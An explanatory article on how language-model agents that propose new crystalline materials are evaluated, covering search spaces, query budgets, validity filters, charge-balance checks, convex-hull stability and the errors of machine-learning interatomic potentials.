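# How language-model agents are evaluated when they propose new materials

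## How a language model searches for materials

Materials discovery is the search for solids that nobody has yet made or described and that have a desired property, such as strength, magnetism or the ability to absorb sunlight. Researchers have long searched by trial and error in the laboratory, and more recently by computer simulation. In the last few years they have also begun to ask large language models what to try next. These neural networks are trained to predict text and learn a good deal of chemistry from the papers and textbooks in their training data.

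### Crystals and the size of the search space

Most candidates (the materials a search proposes for evaluation) are crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern. The unit cell is the smallest block that produces the whole pattern when repeated. Three edge lengths and three angles define its size and shape, and a list of atoms and their positions defines its contents.

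A crystal's composition is the proportion of each element in it. Cu2CdGeS4 has two copper atoms, one cadmium atom and one germanium atom for every four sulphur atoms. A crystal's structure is the full arrangement of its atoms in the unit cell. One composition can take many structures. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, and *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of about 10,000 different carbon structures.

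Crystallographers store structures in a plain text format, the Crystallographic Information File (CIF). For caesium chloride, the file lists the three edge lengths of the repeating cell, each about 4.12 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), three right angles, a caesium atom at (0, 0, 0) and a chlorine atom at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the coordinates are fractions of the edges. Because a CIF is text, a language model can take one in its prompt and write one as its answer. But a readable file can still describe an impossible structure. If the model writes 0.05 for each 0.5, the file still opens, but the two atoms are a tenth of their proper distance apart.

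There are too many possible materials to test one by one. In *Computational Screening of All Stoichiometric Inorganic Materials*, Davies, Butler and colleagues (2016) counted the possible compounds of four elements. There are about 4.4 million ways to choose four of the first 103 elements. Allowing up to eight atoms of each element, and the different electric charges those atoms can carry, raises the count past 10^12. Requiring that the charges sum to zero, and that the element that attracts electrons most strongly carry the negative charge, cuts it to about 10^10. Testing these at one second each would still take more than 300 years. The count also leaves out compounds made only of metals and the many structures each composition can have. For comparison, the main database of known inorganic crystals holds a little over 320,000 entries.

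In practice, researchers limit the search to a fixed set of candidates, called the search space. This set may be a list of 81 ceramics, or every crystal that five chosen metals can form with up to some number of atoms per unit cell.

### The oracle and the query budget

Whatever returns the score of a candidate is the oracle, and the number of scores that a search may ask for is its query budget. Malik, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *MADE*, a set of simulated discovery campaigns, write the arrangement down exactly. The oracle O assigns an energy to every structure in the search space. A search policy π takes the history of structures and energies so far and returns the next structure:

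s_t = π((s_1, E_1), …, (s_{t−1}, E_{t−1})), with E_t = O(s_t) and t ≤ B.

The aim is to include as many new stable materials as possible among the B proposals, where B is 50 in their main experiments. They count queries rather than computing time because they assume that the oracle uses far more resources than choosing the next query.

How true that is depends on the oracle. The usual ones form a rough ladder of cost:

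| Oracle | What it does | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | Returns a value that somebody has already measured or computed | Almost nothing | Covers only the candidates in the table |
| Machine-learning interatomic potential (MLIP) | Estimates energy and forces from patterns in earlier quantum simulations | Milliseconds per step of a simulation | Errors can be large on unfamiliar structures |
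| Density functional theory (DFT) | Computes energy and other properties from an approximate quantum mechanics of the electrons | Seconds per step for a modest system, often hours per material | Systematic errors for some elements |
| Laboratory | Makes the material and measures it | Hours to days | A failure may be the fault of the recipe |

*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals* (2026) compared the speed of five MLIPs with that of DFT on a cluster of 149 atoms. The MLIPs took 6 to 65 milliseconds per simulation step and DFT took about 20 seconds, making the MLIPs roughly 300 to 3,000 times faster. The same experiments showed that a low error on held-out test data does not guarantee that a simulation stays physically sensible. Stability is even harder to predict because it depends on small differences between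 a candidate's energy and that of competing materials (its energy above the hull). According to *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026), a low average energy error is a poor guide to which materials an MLIP will predict to be stable.

DFT makes mistakes too, and laboratory experiments sometimes reveal them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) had robots try to make 57 compounds that DFT placed on or very near the line of stability. The robots ran 353 experiments in 17 days and made 36 of the compounds, with four more cases unclear. Only 30% of the recipes worked, so one failed recipe is weak evidence against a material. But in three of the failures, the team suspected that the DFT calculation was wrong. Every attempt at La5Mn5O16 produced LaMnO3, a compound that chemists make routinely but that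 DFT had wrongly rated as highly unstable.

An oracle that takes more computation is not always more accurate. In *Correcting DFT formation energies towards experimental accuracy using foundational MLIPs*, Reents, Bercx and Pizzi (2026) found that an MLIP trained on a better grade of DFT predicted measured formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) with an error more than 40% lower than that of the less computationally demanding grade of DFT that most databases use. To interpret a score, readers therefore need to know which oracle produced it and what data that oracle was trained on.

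### One search, round by round

Zheng, Jia and Fung (2026), in *LATHE*, published a complete log of a small search. They started from Cu2CdGeS4 and wanted a band gap of 1.0 electronvolt (eV), give or take 0.1. The band gap is the energy that frees an electron to carry current, and it largely determines which light a material absorbs. The starting structure had a predicted gap of 0.309 eV. The composition stayed fixed and the search could change only the geometry. Each round went as follows:

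1. Propose. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the CIF of a current structure, its present and target gaps, the kinds of edit allowed, and a record of every earlier attempt with its result. It answered with an instruction in English.
2. Build. A second model, GPT-5.4-nano, translated the instruction into settings for a numerical optimiser, which moved the atoms.
3. Check. An MLIP relaxed the new structure, meaning that it let the atoms and the cell shift until the forces on them nearly vanished. If the structure slid back to its starting point, or the edit did not survive in the intended direction, the program rejected it.
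4. Evaluate. A machine-learning model predicted the gap of the relaxed structure. The program accepted the edit only if the gap had moved closer to the target.
5. Feed back. The edit and its outcome went into the record, and so into the next prompt.

Half of the sixteen rounds are enough to follow the search:

| Round | Starts from | Proposed edit | Gap before relaxation (eV) | Gap after (eV) | Accepted? |
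|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | Stretch the cell by 5% | 0.287 | 0.304 | No, slid back |
| 6 | Input | Stretch the cell by 10% | 0.804 | 0.304 | No, slid back |
| 7 | Input | Open the S–Cu–S angles towards 109.47° | 0.444 | 0.432 | Yes |
| 8 | Round 7 | Stretch the cell by 5% | 0.394 | 0.368 | No, further from target |
| 11 | Round 7 | Reduce copper's neighbours from 4 to 3 | 0.841 | 1.152 | Yes |
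| 12 | Round 11 | Shorten the Cu–S bonds by 5% | 1.088 | 1.151 | Yes |
| 13 | Round 12 | Shorten the Cu–S bonds by 5% | 1.159 | 1.072 | No, slid back |
| 16 | Round 12 | Shrink the cell by 2% | 1.065 | 1.062 | Yes, on target |

Round 6 shows why the check is needed. Without relaxation, the stretched crystal looks like a big step towards the target, but it would spring back as soon as the atoms could move. Nearly all of the progress came in round 11. The program accepted round 12 for a gain of a thousandth of an electronvolt, which is surely far below the predictor's error. In round 13, the relaxed crystal had a gap inside the target window, but the program rejected it because the matching software treated it as the same structure as its parent. Two structures that count as identical can therefore differ by 0.08 eV in predicted gap, so the details of the acceptance rule helped determine when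 this search counted as a success.

The language model's weights stayed fixed during the run, and only the growing record in the prompt carried over from round to round. This is in-context feedback. Bayesian optimisation, the standard alternative, refits a statistical model to the results after every query. In-context feedback needs no training, but it depends on what fits in the prompt and how the model uses it. Malik and colleagues, for example, cap the record that their composition planner receives at 20 past structures.

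### The four jobs

In that run the language models directed other software, which is one of four jobs researchers give them. A test suited to one job can be useless for another.

The simplest search method is choosing from a finite list. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, gave models a list of steel compositions already tested, with the strength of each, followed by a numbered list of untested ones. The model had to reply with a single number. The program then looked up the strength of that steel and added it to the record. Since the strength of every listed steel is already known, the experimenters know which candidate is best, can count the queries needed to reach it, and can repeat the search from 25 different starting points. Every candidate is a real material, so they don't need to check whether proposals are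 valid. The weakness is that the lists are short. Theirs had between 81 and 921 entries, whereas the study behind the shortest list originally considered around 605,000 compositions, and another published search space has over 98 million. The order of a long list can also matter, since one model almost never picked a steel beyond the first hundred places.

A language model can also propose compositions freely while other programs predict their structures and energies. *Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents* (Takahara, Mizoguchi and Liu, 2025) describes MatAgent, a system in which the language model writes only a formula. A diffusion model, which generates structures by removing noise step by step, then suggests several arrangements of the atoms. A neural network estimates the formation energy of each, and the language model receives the lowest estimate as feedback.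 A poor score can therefore come from a bad formula, a bad guess at the structure or a bad estimate of the energy. The team counted a proposal as a success if it came within 0.25 eV per atom of the target, a margin chosen to allow for errors in the other two programs. This margin is wide, given that many evaluations treat a material as unpromising once it lies 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. A fair test of the language model's proposals keeps the structure generator and the scorer fixed and changes only the source of the formulas.

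Writing a full structure is harder than choosing from a list, because the model must produce every length, angle and coordinate itself. The output may be physically impossible, so the evaluation has to check validity before stability and novelty. Zheng and colleagues used 40 tasks that required specific changes to a given crystal. GPT-4o succeeded on 45% when it wrote the new CIF directly, while their agent, which left the geometry to an optimiser, succeeded on 87.5%. The two systems used different language models, so the gap reflects both the benefit of the tool and the difference between the models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result does not show how well a current model writes a CIF.

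When the model directs other tools, the final score reflects the performance of the whole system. In the agent that Malik and colleagues built on GPT-5.1, the model can call a crystal generator, write a structure by hand, score a pool of candidates with an MLIP, and choose one for the oracle. A strong result might come entirely from the generator. Removing or replacing one component at a time under the same query budget would help show what each contributes, and the comparison should include a version in which no language model makes the decisions.

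### What reasoning and tools add

A plain language model produces its answer directly, one piece of text after another. A reasoning model is trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers, so it can compare candidates or check that the charges in a formula balance. The two can behave quite differently on the same task, and many models now let the user turn reasoning on or off. Demir and colleagues turned it off for all five of their models, so their results don't show what reasoning would have added.

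An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, using their results to choose its next step. The model runs inside ordinary software, which *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes as a harness. The harness sends a query to the model, turns the response into instructions for a tool, and repeats until the model signals that the task is done or a limit on the number of rounds is reached. Tools help with two known weaknesses of language models. *Role of Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Oche and Biswas, 2025) points out that a language model on its own cannot consult a database and may state wrong facts with confidence. Language models are also bad at exact geometry.

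Tools also make it harder to count how many evaluations an agent uses. Malik and colleagues' agent may take up to ten steps of reasoning and tool use before each oracle query, and the MLIP scores it collects in those steps don't count toward its limit of 50 queries. That is reasonable if each query represents a week of laboratory work. In the benchmark, however, the oracle is another MLIP, so the limit only simulates the scarcity of experiments.

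### What an evaluation has to answer

Whatever job the model has, an evaluation must check whether a proposed material is physically possible, stable, new and useful, and whether the search found it faster than other methods would have. Meeting one of these criteria doesn't imply meeting the others. For example, a known mineral copied from a database is possible and stable but not new, and a random generator produces many new structures that are unstable.

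In the Cu2CdGeS4 run, relaxation showed that the final structure is at a local energy minimum, but not that it is stable against competing compounds. The acceptance rule compared each structure with its parent, not with a database of known materials. A machine-learning model estimated the useful property, and no DFT calculation or measurement confirmed the estimate. Nine of ten repeat runs reached the target window within 50 rounds, and the successful runs took a median of 13. Zheng and colleagues did not test random edits in the same loop, so we can't tell whether 13 rounds is fast.

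## Checking whether a proposed crystal is physically possible

Calculating a crystal's energy takes computing time, so most evaluations first put every proposal through a validity filter, a set of quick tests for features that no real crystal has, such as two atoms in almost the same place. The share of proposals that pass, called the validity rate, depends on which tests the evaluators chose, how strictly they set them and which failed attempts they counted.

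### The filter, test by test

Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, set out a full filter for programs that generate crystals. They take 2,500 structures from each program and require six things of each structure:

1. Standard software can read the CIF.
2. Every pair of atoms is more than 0.7 Å apart. The shortest ordinary chemical bond, in the hydrogen molecule, is 0.74 Å.
3. The mass density lies between 0.01 and 25 g/cm³, and there are between 0.00001 and 0.5 atoms per cubic ångström. Osmium, the densest element, reaches about 22.6 g/cm³.
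4. The cell edges measure 1 to 100 Å and the angles lie between 0 and 180 degrees.
5. The software can assign a space group, one of the 230 possible sets of symmetries. The group with no symmetry beyond repetition counts too, so a lopsided crystal can pass.
6. The electric charges of the atoms can sum to zero.

A structure that fails any one test is invalid, and the benchmark drops it before calculating stability.

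These limits are loose, as the caesium chloride file with the misplaced chlorine atom shows. If the model writes each chlorine coordinate as 0.05 instead of 0.5, the atoms are 0.36 Å apart and the filter rejects the file. If it writes 0.1, they are 0.71 Å apart, which the filter accepts. The density is a normal 4 g/cm³ and the charges balance, so the file passes even though the atoms are a fifth of their proper distance apart.

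Older checks were even looser. Xie, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation*, counted a structure as valid if all its atoms were more than 0.5 Å apart, a criterion they called relatively weak. They counted a composition as valid if its charges could balance, and reported the two results as separate percentages, which don't show how many crystals passed both checks. One of their baselines scored 77.5% on structure and 76.4% on composition, so the share passing both could be anywhere from 54% to 76%.

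Later teams adapted the limits to their own purposes. *CrystalReasoner* (2026), which trains a language model to generate crystal structures, kept the 0.5 Å minimum distance between atoms and added limits on the unit cell. *Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* (2026) set the minimum at 1.5 Å in a search for magnetic compounds of metals. The higher minimum suits metals but would reject calcite, the main mineral in limestone, because its carbon and oxygen atoms are about 1.3 Å apart.

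| Filter | Minimum distance | Cell edges | Cell angles | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.5 Å | None stated | None stated | Charge balance, as a separate rate |
| Betala and colleagues | 0.7 Å | 1–100 Å | 0–180° | Density, space group, charge balance |
| *CrystalReasoner* | 0.5 Å | At least 1.1 Å | 20–160° | Cell volume of at least 1 Å³ |
| *Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* | 1.5 Å | None stated | None stated | Fully occupied sites, whole numbers of atoms |

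### Charge neutrality, and the real materials that fail it

Chemists assign each atom in a compound an oxidation state, the charge it would have if it fully gave up or took the electrons it bonds with. The charges in a compound must cancel:

Σ x_i q_i = 0,

where x_i is the number of atoms of element i and q_i is their oxidation state. Take Mg2O. Magnesium gives up two electrons and oxygen takes two, so the sum is 2 × (+2) + (−2) = +2, and the formula fails. MgO balances.

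Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, use Mg2O to explain SMACT, the open-source package behind most such checks. SMACT looks up the oxidation states each element can take and tries every combination. It accepts a formula if any combination makes the charges sum to zero and gives the lower charge to the element that attracts electrons more strongly. The second condition rules out table salt with sodium at −1 and chlorine at +1, even though those charges also sum to zero.

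Some common materials fail a charge-balance test that gives all atoms of an element the same charge, as SMACT's published algorithm does. Magnetite, an iron ore, is Fe3O4. Its four oxygen atoms take eight electrons, so its three iron atoms must have a total charge of +8, or 2⅔ each, which is not a whole number. In the real crystal, one iron atom is at +2 and two are at +3. *Adaptable Method for Crystal Design across Diverse Constraints and Objectives* (2024) gives each atom its own charge and so accepts magnetite. But it also excludes rare charge states such as +7 for chlorine, which occurs in potassium perchlorate, KClO4.

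Alloys are a bigger problem because metal atoms share their electrons across the whole crystal and mix in almost any proportion, so a charge count is a poor test of whether an alloy can exist. Xie and colleagues ran the original SMACT check on MP-20, a set of about 45,000 crystals that are mostly known from experiment, and only about half passed. When they accepted every composition made entirely of metals, the pass rate rose to 91%.

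Betala and colleagues loosened the check further, in four steps:

1. If the structure is a metal, every atom gets a charge of zero and the structure passes.
2. Otherwise, standard software tries to assign charges from the structure.
3. If that fails, the program looks for a balanced combination among the states on record for each element in large databases.
4. If none exists, it tries every state ever reported, however odd, and rejects the structure if the elements that attract electrons more strongly tend to end up with the higher charges.

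The team tested the new check on five random samples of 1,000 structures from LeMat-Bulk, a collection of about 5 million computed crystals. SMACT passed 82.7% and the new check passed 94.3%. Structures that passed only the new check made up 12.6% of the total, and many of them contained rare earths. Those that passed only SMACT made up 1.0%. This 1.0% measures disagreement between the two checks, although the team calls it a false-positive rate. Nobody ran the new check on crystals known to be impossible, so it is unknown how many of those it would accept. Step 3 is also very permissive, because it accepts any balanced combination, however rare the states in it.

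Mastej and colleagues wrote a program with adjustable strictness, which can require each oxidation state to account for at least a chosen fraction of that element's entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals. Without this requirement, 94.6% of MP-20 passes. When the fraction is one half and the program also drops states with fewer than three entries, only 59.7% passes. At that setting each element keeps at most one state, so at most one of the manganese oxides MnO, MnO2 and Mn2O7 can pass. Mastej and colleagues therefore treat the strict settings as a measure of how common the chemistry is, and count only charge balance and the attraction rule as tests of validity. A validity rate that depends on the stricter settings penalises a model for proposing unusual but real chemistry.

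### What a high rate leaves open

Mastej and colleagues tested six crystal generators under the ordinary rules. The generators' pass rates ranged from 90.8% to 95.6%, compared with 94.6% for the real materials in MP-20. These rates leave little room to rank the generators, and a program that copied entries from a database would do about as well as any of them.

A high validity rate is also weak evidence that the proposed crystals are stable. Among the generators' outputs, the median energy above the hull was only 0.011 eV per atom higher for compositions that failed the plain charge test than for those that passed. In *CrystalAR* (2026), one variant of a crystal generator reached 96% validity, but only one of its 2,500 attempts was stable, unique and novel. Of the randomly assembled crystals that Betala and colleagues used as a baseline, 97% were valid but only 0.1% were stable.

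Training a generator to pass the SMACT filter does not necessarily make it propose more novel, near-stable structures. Mastej and colleagues rewarded a generator for each composition that passed, and the average reward rose from 0.83 to 0.94. But the share of its structures that were unique, novel and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull fell slightly, from 7.6% to 7.0%. Most of its compositions already passed before this training, so the reward could change little.

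The filter also doesn't check whether the overall arrangement of atoms resembles that of a real crystal. *Orbitol* (Žugec, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2026) counted structures with no symmetry beyond repetition, all of which can pass the space-group test. Such structures make up 1.7% of the MP-20 training data but 21% to 28% of the output of three generators trained without symmetry rules, even after relaxation.

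### How language models fail

A language model produces text and can get the layout wrong, whereas specialised generators usually produce numbers in a fixed layout. *CrystalICL* (2025) shows an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model since superseded. The prompt asked for SnReN3, gave a template and told the model to return only element symbols and numbers. The reply added equals signs, units and an English heading, so a strict parser would reject it.

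A lenient reader would find a second fault, because the reply lists four nitrogen atoms instead of three. The distance test would pass the structure, since no two atoms are closer than about 2.5 Å. The charge test might catch the extra nitrogen. With nitrogen at its usual −3, the requested formula balances with tin at +4 and rhenium at +5, but four nitrogens need +12, and tin and rhenium can supply at most +11. A check that allows rarer nitrogen states could still pass the formula. When the request names a composition, the evaluation therefore needs to compare the requested and delivered formulas separately.

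Truncated output can cause the same fault. If an answer hits its length limit partway through a line, the file is probably unreadable. If it stops between two atoms, the file may open normally but describe a different compound. *CrystalReasoner* guards against this by requiring a closing marker after the structure, followed by the model's end-of-output signal. An answer without them earns no reward during training, whatever crystal it contains. A separate score measures whether the text can be read as a structure.

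Current models rarely make formatting errors, at least on a related task. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) gave 300 molecules to each of nine models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol returned an answer every time, but GPT-6 Astra got the element counts wrong for 9 molecules and GPT-6.1 Sol for 14. These rates may not carry over to crystals, because molecules have no repeating cell. *AtomWorld* (2025) tests file handling for crystals separately by asking models to repair corrupted CIFs and to write valid ones for simple, well-known structures.

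Validity checks do not detect repeated answers, so a model that writes the same valid crystal 100 times scores 100% on validity. Detecting the repetition requires a separate count of distinct structures.

Retries can change the validity rate more than the choice of model does. In the search for magnetic compounds, the program sent the language model a description of the errors in each invalid file and allowed up to five attempts. Suppose a model writes a valid file 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. With five attempts, 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of requests produce a valid file, at an average of 2.8 calls per request. Feedback should raise the figure further, unless the model keeps making the same mistake. Either 30% or 83% can accurately be reported as a validity rate, but the 83% reflects the checking program as well as the model.

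Filtering can also raise the validity rate. Betala and colleagues let teams filter their structures before submitting them, so a team's validity rate on their leaderboard may be higher than the rate for everything its model generated.

### The denominator

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests and gives 700 valid answers, of which 200 are stable, unique and novel. Its success rate is 20% of requests or 29% of valid proposals. A second model also receives 1,000 requests and gives 300 valid answers, of which 120 are stable, unique and novel. Its success rate is 12% of requests or 40% of valid proposals. The first model therefore ranks higher when success is measured per request, and the second ranks higher when it is measured per valid proposal.

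The rate per request measures what the model itself delivers. The rate per valid proposal estimates what share of oracle queries will succeed, because the filter removes invalid candidates first. If retries turned the 1,000 requests into 2,500 calls, the first model's 200 finds are 8% of calls, which matters when calls are expensive.

Published work uses all of these conventions. Betala and colleagues divide by the number of submissions and count only valid structures as successes, so no later score can exceed the validity rate. *Crys-JEPA* (Liu, Kazeev and colleagues, 2026) reports one rate for structures that are stable, unique and novel, and another that also requires validity. *TRACE* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2026) calculates its hit rate only over candidates that reach property evaluation, and separately reports a rate over all scheduled attempts. *PhononBench* (2025) lists how many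 crystals each generator produced, how many files were distinct, how many relaxed successfully and how many kept their structure when the atoms vibrated, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

For two validity rates to be comparable, each report has to state:

- the model, its date, the prompt and the limit on output length
- the number of requests, the number of calls and the rule for retries
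- what happened to unreadable, truncated and missing answers
- every threshold, the software version, the list of allowed oxidation states and the treatment of alloys
- the pass rate for each test and for all tests together
- the pass rate of known materials under the same filter
- whether anyone relaxed, filtered or de-duplicated the structures before counting
- the denominator of every percentage

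## Estimating whether a proposed crystal would be stable

A crystal that passes the validity filter can still be unstable, because its atoms may have less energy in some other arrangement. To find out, researchers calculate the candidate's energy and compare it with the energies of the materials it could turn into. The result depends on which materials they include and how they obtain each energy.

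### Formation energy and the convex hull

The formation energy of a compound is its energy minus the energy of the pure elements it contains. Per atom, it is

E_f = (E_total − Σ n_i μ_i) / Σ n_i,

where E_total is the energy of the unit cell, n_i is the number of atoms of element i, and μ_i is the energy per atom of that pure element. A negative value means that the elements lower their energy by combining.

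A candidate's stability also depends on the other compounds its elements can form. Suppose that A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV per atom, and a model proposes AB3 at −0.20. The four atoms of AB3 could instead become one unit of AB and two atoms of pure B. Half the atoms would then have −0.50 eV each and half would have zero, an average of −0.25. AB3 lies 0.05 eV per atom above that mixture, so it could lower its energy by splitting into AB and B.

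On a graph of formation energy against the fraction of B, the lowest-energy mixtures form a line under all the known materials, like a string pulled tight from below. This line is the convex hull. With more elements it becomes a surface, but the calculation is the same:

E_above = E_f(candidate) − min Σ f_k E_f(k).

Here f_k is the share of atoms in reference material k, and the minimum is over all mixtures with the candidate's overall composition. A negative result means the candidate has lower energy than any known alternative.

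If the database also contains AB2, at −0.45, AB3 could split into AB2 and B, with three quarters of its atoms in AB2, and the hull at AB3 drops to about −0.34. The table also includes a third case, in which the database contains only the pure elements.

| Reference set | Hull at AB3 (eV per atom) | AB3 relative to the hull | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.03 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
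| A, B | 0 | 0.20 below | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A, B, AB | −0.25 | 0.05 above | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A, B, AB, AB2 | −0.34 | 0.14 above | Fail | Fail | Fail |

AB3 is the same crystal with the same energy in every row, so its formation energy would look good throughout. Formation energy alone is therefore a poor test of stability. According to Betala and colleagues, it also favours strongly bonded compounds of elements that attract electrons, regardless of their competitors.

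The choice of reference set has a large effect. Betala and colleagues scored the same generated structures against MP-20 and against LeMat-Bulk, which is about a hundred times larger. PLaID++, a language model trained with stability scores from MLIPs, had 27.2% of its structures at or below the MP-20 hull but only 6.4% at or below the LeMat-Bulk hull. For Crystal-GFN, a generator that builds each crystal through a series of choices, the share fell from 5.7% to zero. Its crystals that passed against MP-20 probably had unusual compositions for which MP-20 contains few competitors, as in the first row of the table. LeMat-Bulk is also incomplete, so a crystal that passes against it could still turn out to be unstable.

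### Where the thresholds come from

A search that only accepts candidates at or below the hull will reject many materials that exist. Diamond, for example, is higher in energy than graphite, but an energy barrier keeps it from converting. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Sun and colleagues of the main database of known inorganic crystals. According to DFT, about half of the materials were on the hull, and 90% of the rest were within 0.067 eV per atom of it. So roughly 95% of known materials lie within 0.067 eV per atom of the hull, and the common threshold of 0.1 eV per atom leaves some room for outliers.

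Betala and colleagues classify structures at or below zero as stable and those above zero, up to 0.1, as metastable. They report the two shares separately, so the total share within 0.1 is their sum. A tighter threshold also leaves fewer successes to find, which matters for closed-loop tests such as Malik and colleagues' simulated campaigns.

### Relaxing the structure first

The reference materials in a hull are relaxed, so the candidate must also be relaxed for a fair comparison. A proposed crystal with slightly misplaced atoms has extra energy that would disappear if the atoms could move.

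By default, Betala and colleagues score structures as submitted, because they want to measure the geometry that the generator produced. They also publish results after relaxing every structure with UMA, one of the MLIPs they use. Each relaxation stops when the largest force falls below 0.02 eV per ångström or after 500 steps. Relaxation raised the share of structures at or below the hull from 0.1% to 17.6% for ADiT, a generator that did no relaxation of its own. LLaMat3-CIF, a language model trained to write crystal files, placed atoms too close together in many structures. Relaxation moved them apart and raised the model's validity rate from 15.4% to 69.8%.

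Anyone who plans to make a material will relax its structure first, so the relaxed figures better predict what a discovery project would get. Comparing them with the raw figures shows how much of that success came from the relaxation program. Relaxation can also turn a proposal into a different crystal, so novelty checks should use the relaxed structure.

### Why each MLIP needs its own hull

Most evaluations save time by using an MLIP instead of DFT. Comparing a candidate's MLIP energy with an existing hull built from DFT energies can give a misleading estimate of stability, because each MLIP has systematic errors that depend on its training data and the DFT hull doesn't share them.

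Suppose an MLIP predicts energies that are 0.03 eV per atom too low for every compound of A and B but correct for the pure elements. It puts AB3 at −0.23. The DFT hull at that composition is −0.25, so AB3 appears to be only 0.02 above the hull and passes a threshold of 0.03, although its true distance is 0.05. If the MLIP also calculates the energy of AB, it gets −0.53, which moves the hull at AB3 to −0.265. AB3 is then 0.035 above the hull and correctly fails. Half of the error cancels in this case, and three quarters would cancel with AB2 in the reference set, because more of the competing mixture would be a compound with the same error.

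LeMat-GenBench, Betala and colleagues' benchmark, builds its hulls this way:

1. Three MLIPs (MACE-MP, UMA and Orb-v3) each calculate the energies of all the structures in LeMat-Bulk.
2. For each candidate, the program selects the reference materials that contain only the candidate's elements.
3. Each MLIP builds a hull from its own energies and measures the candidate's distance from it.
4. The program averages the three distances and reports their spread.

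To test the idea, the team took DFT's stability labels for LeMat-Bulk as the truth and measured how well each MLIP recovered them. They used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted-stable structures that are stable and recall R is the share of stable structures that the MLIP predicts to be stable. At a threshold of 0.01 eV per atom, switching from the DFT hull to the MLIP's own hull raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.81 for Orb-v3 and from 0.67 to 0.83 for UMA. The average error in hull distance fell from 0.012 eV per atom for both models to 0.008 for Orb-v3 and 0.007 for UMA.

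The case for averaging is weaker. On its own hulls, the three-model average had an error of 0.011, worse than Orb-v3 or UMA alone. The team keeps MACE-MP, the least accurate of the three, because the other two share training data and might make the same mistakes. That precaution is reasonable, but there is no sign in this test that it improves accuracy. The paper also reports an error of 0.035 for the average with the DFT hull, worse than every single model. This can't be right if all the figures cover the same structures, since the error of an average never exceeds the average of the individual models' errors. The single-model comparisons are better evidence for the method.

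The scores can be checked against known materials. Of 2,500 already synthesized materials sampled from MP-20, only 2.2% were rated stable and another 63.2% metastable. Crystals generated by PLaID++ scored better, at 6.4% and 67.6%, although nobody has shown that they can be made. The averaging probably explains part of the low stable share. A material that is already in the reference set can't lie below any MLIP's hull, so its average distance is zero only if all three MLIPs place it exactly on the hull. With UMA alone, 4.0% of the known materials were rated stable, and 10.7% were after relaxation with UMA. A threshold of exactly zero is therefore much stricter here than in Sun and colleagues' DFT survey, where about half of known materials passed.

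Older results from this benchmark are out of date because Betala and colleagues recomputed all the energy-based figures in November 2026 with a corrected set of MLIPs. Before the correction, 12.4% of PLaID++'s structures were rated stable, almost twice the current share.

### How MLIPs err near the hull

*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, the main public test of how well MLIPs predict stability. Its test set has about 215,000 crystals, created by putting different elements into known structures. About 33,000 of them, or 15%, are stable according to DFT. A model receives the unrelaxed structure and has to predict how far the relaxed one lies from the hull.

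The benchmark uses a DFT hull for every model. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the test is meant for MLIPs that screen candidates before a DFT calculation, so it should expose their systematic errors. A hull computed with the model's own energies suits an MLIP that replaces DFT altogether, and evaluations of generated crystals generally use MLIPs that way.

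Most classification errors occur close to the hull. Riebesell and colleagues use the term "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error is larger than the material's distance from the stability threshold. A typical error there is enough to make an unstable material look stable. A model with a lower average error can still have lower precision. CGCNN+P, an older neural network, had a lower error than its relative CGCNN (0.113 against 0.138 eV per atom), but its precision was 39% against CGCNN's 44%. Its predicted distances from the hull clustered more tightly around zero, where small errors change the classification.

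The models in the 2025 paper were also more likely to call a material 0.2 above the hull stable than to call one 0.2 below it unstable, so every model in the main comparison predicted too many stable materials. Riebesell and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too many stable materials, which biased the models' predictions toward low energies.

The error in a model's count of stable materials can be calculated from its published recall and precision. The number of materials it predicts to be stable, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision. The table applies this to five models from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard as of late November 2026. The newest model's recall is calculated from its precision and its F1 score of 0.935.

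| MLIP | Added | Average error (eV per atom) | Precision | Recall | Predicted number of stable materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 0.075 | 44% | 80% | 82% too high |
| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 0.057 | 58% | 80% | 38% too high |
| eqV2 S DeNS | October 2024 | 0.036 | 77% | 86% | 12% too high |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 0.018 | 93% | 92% | About right |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 0.017 | 93% | 94% | About right |

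Training data explains much of the improvement. One version of eSEN, trained on 1.58 million structures, had an error of 0.033 and a precision of 80%. The table gives the figures for another version of nearly the same size, trained on 113 million structures. This fits Riebesell and colleagues' explanation, although it doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more high-energy data. Progress has since slowed, as the leading F1 score was already 0.925 in March 2025. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a 2026 talk, Jain pointed out that models trained on such large collections are hard to test on unfamiliar materials.

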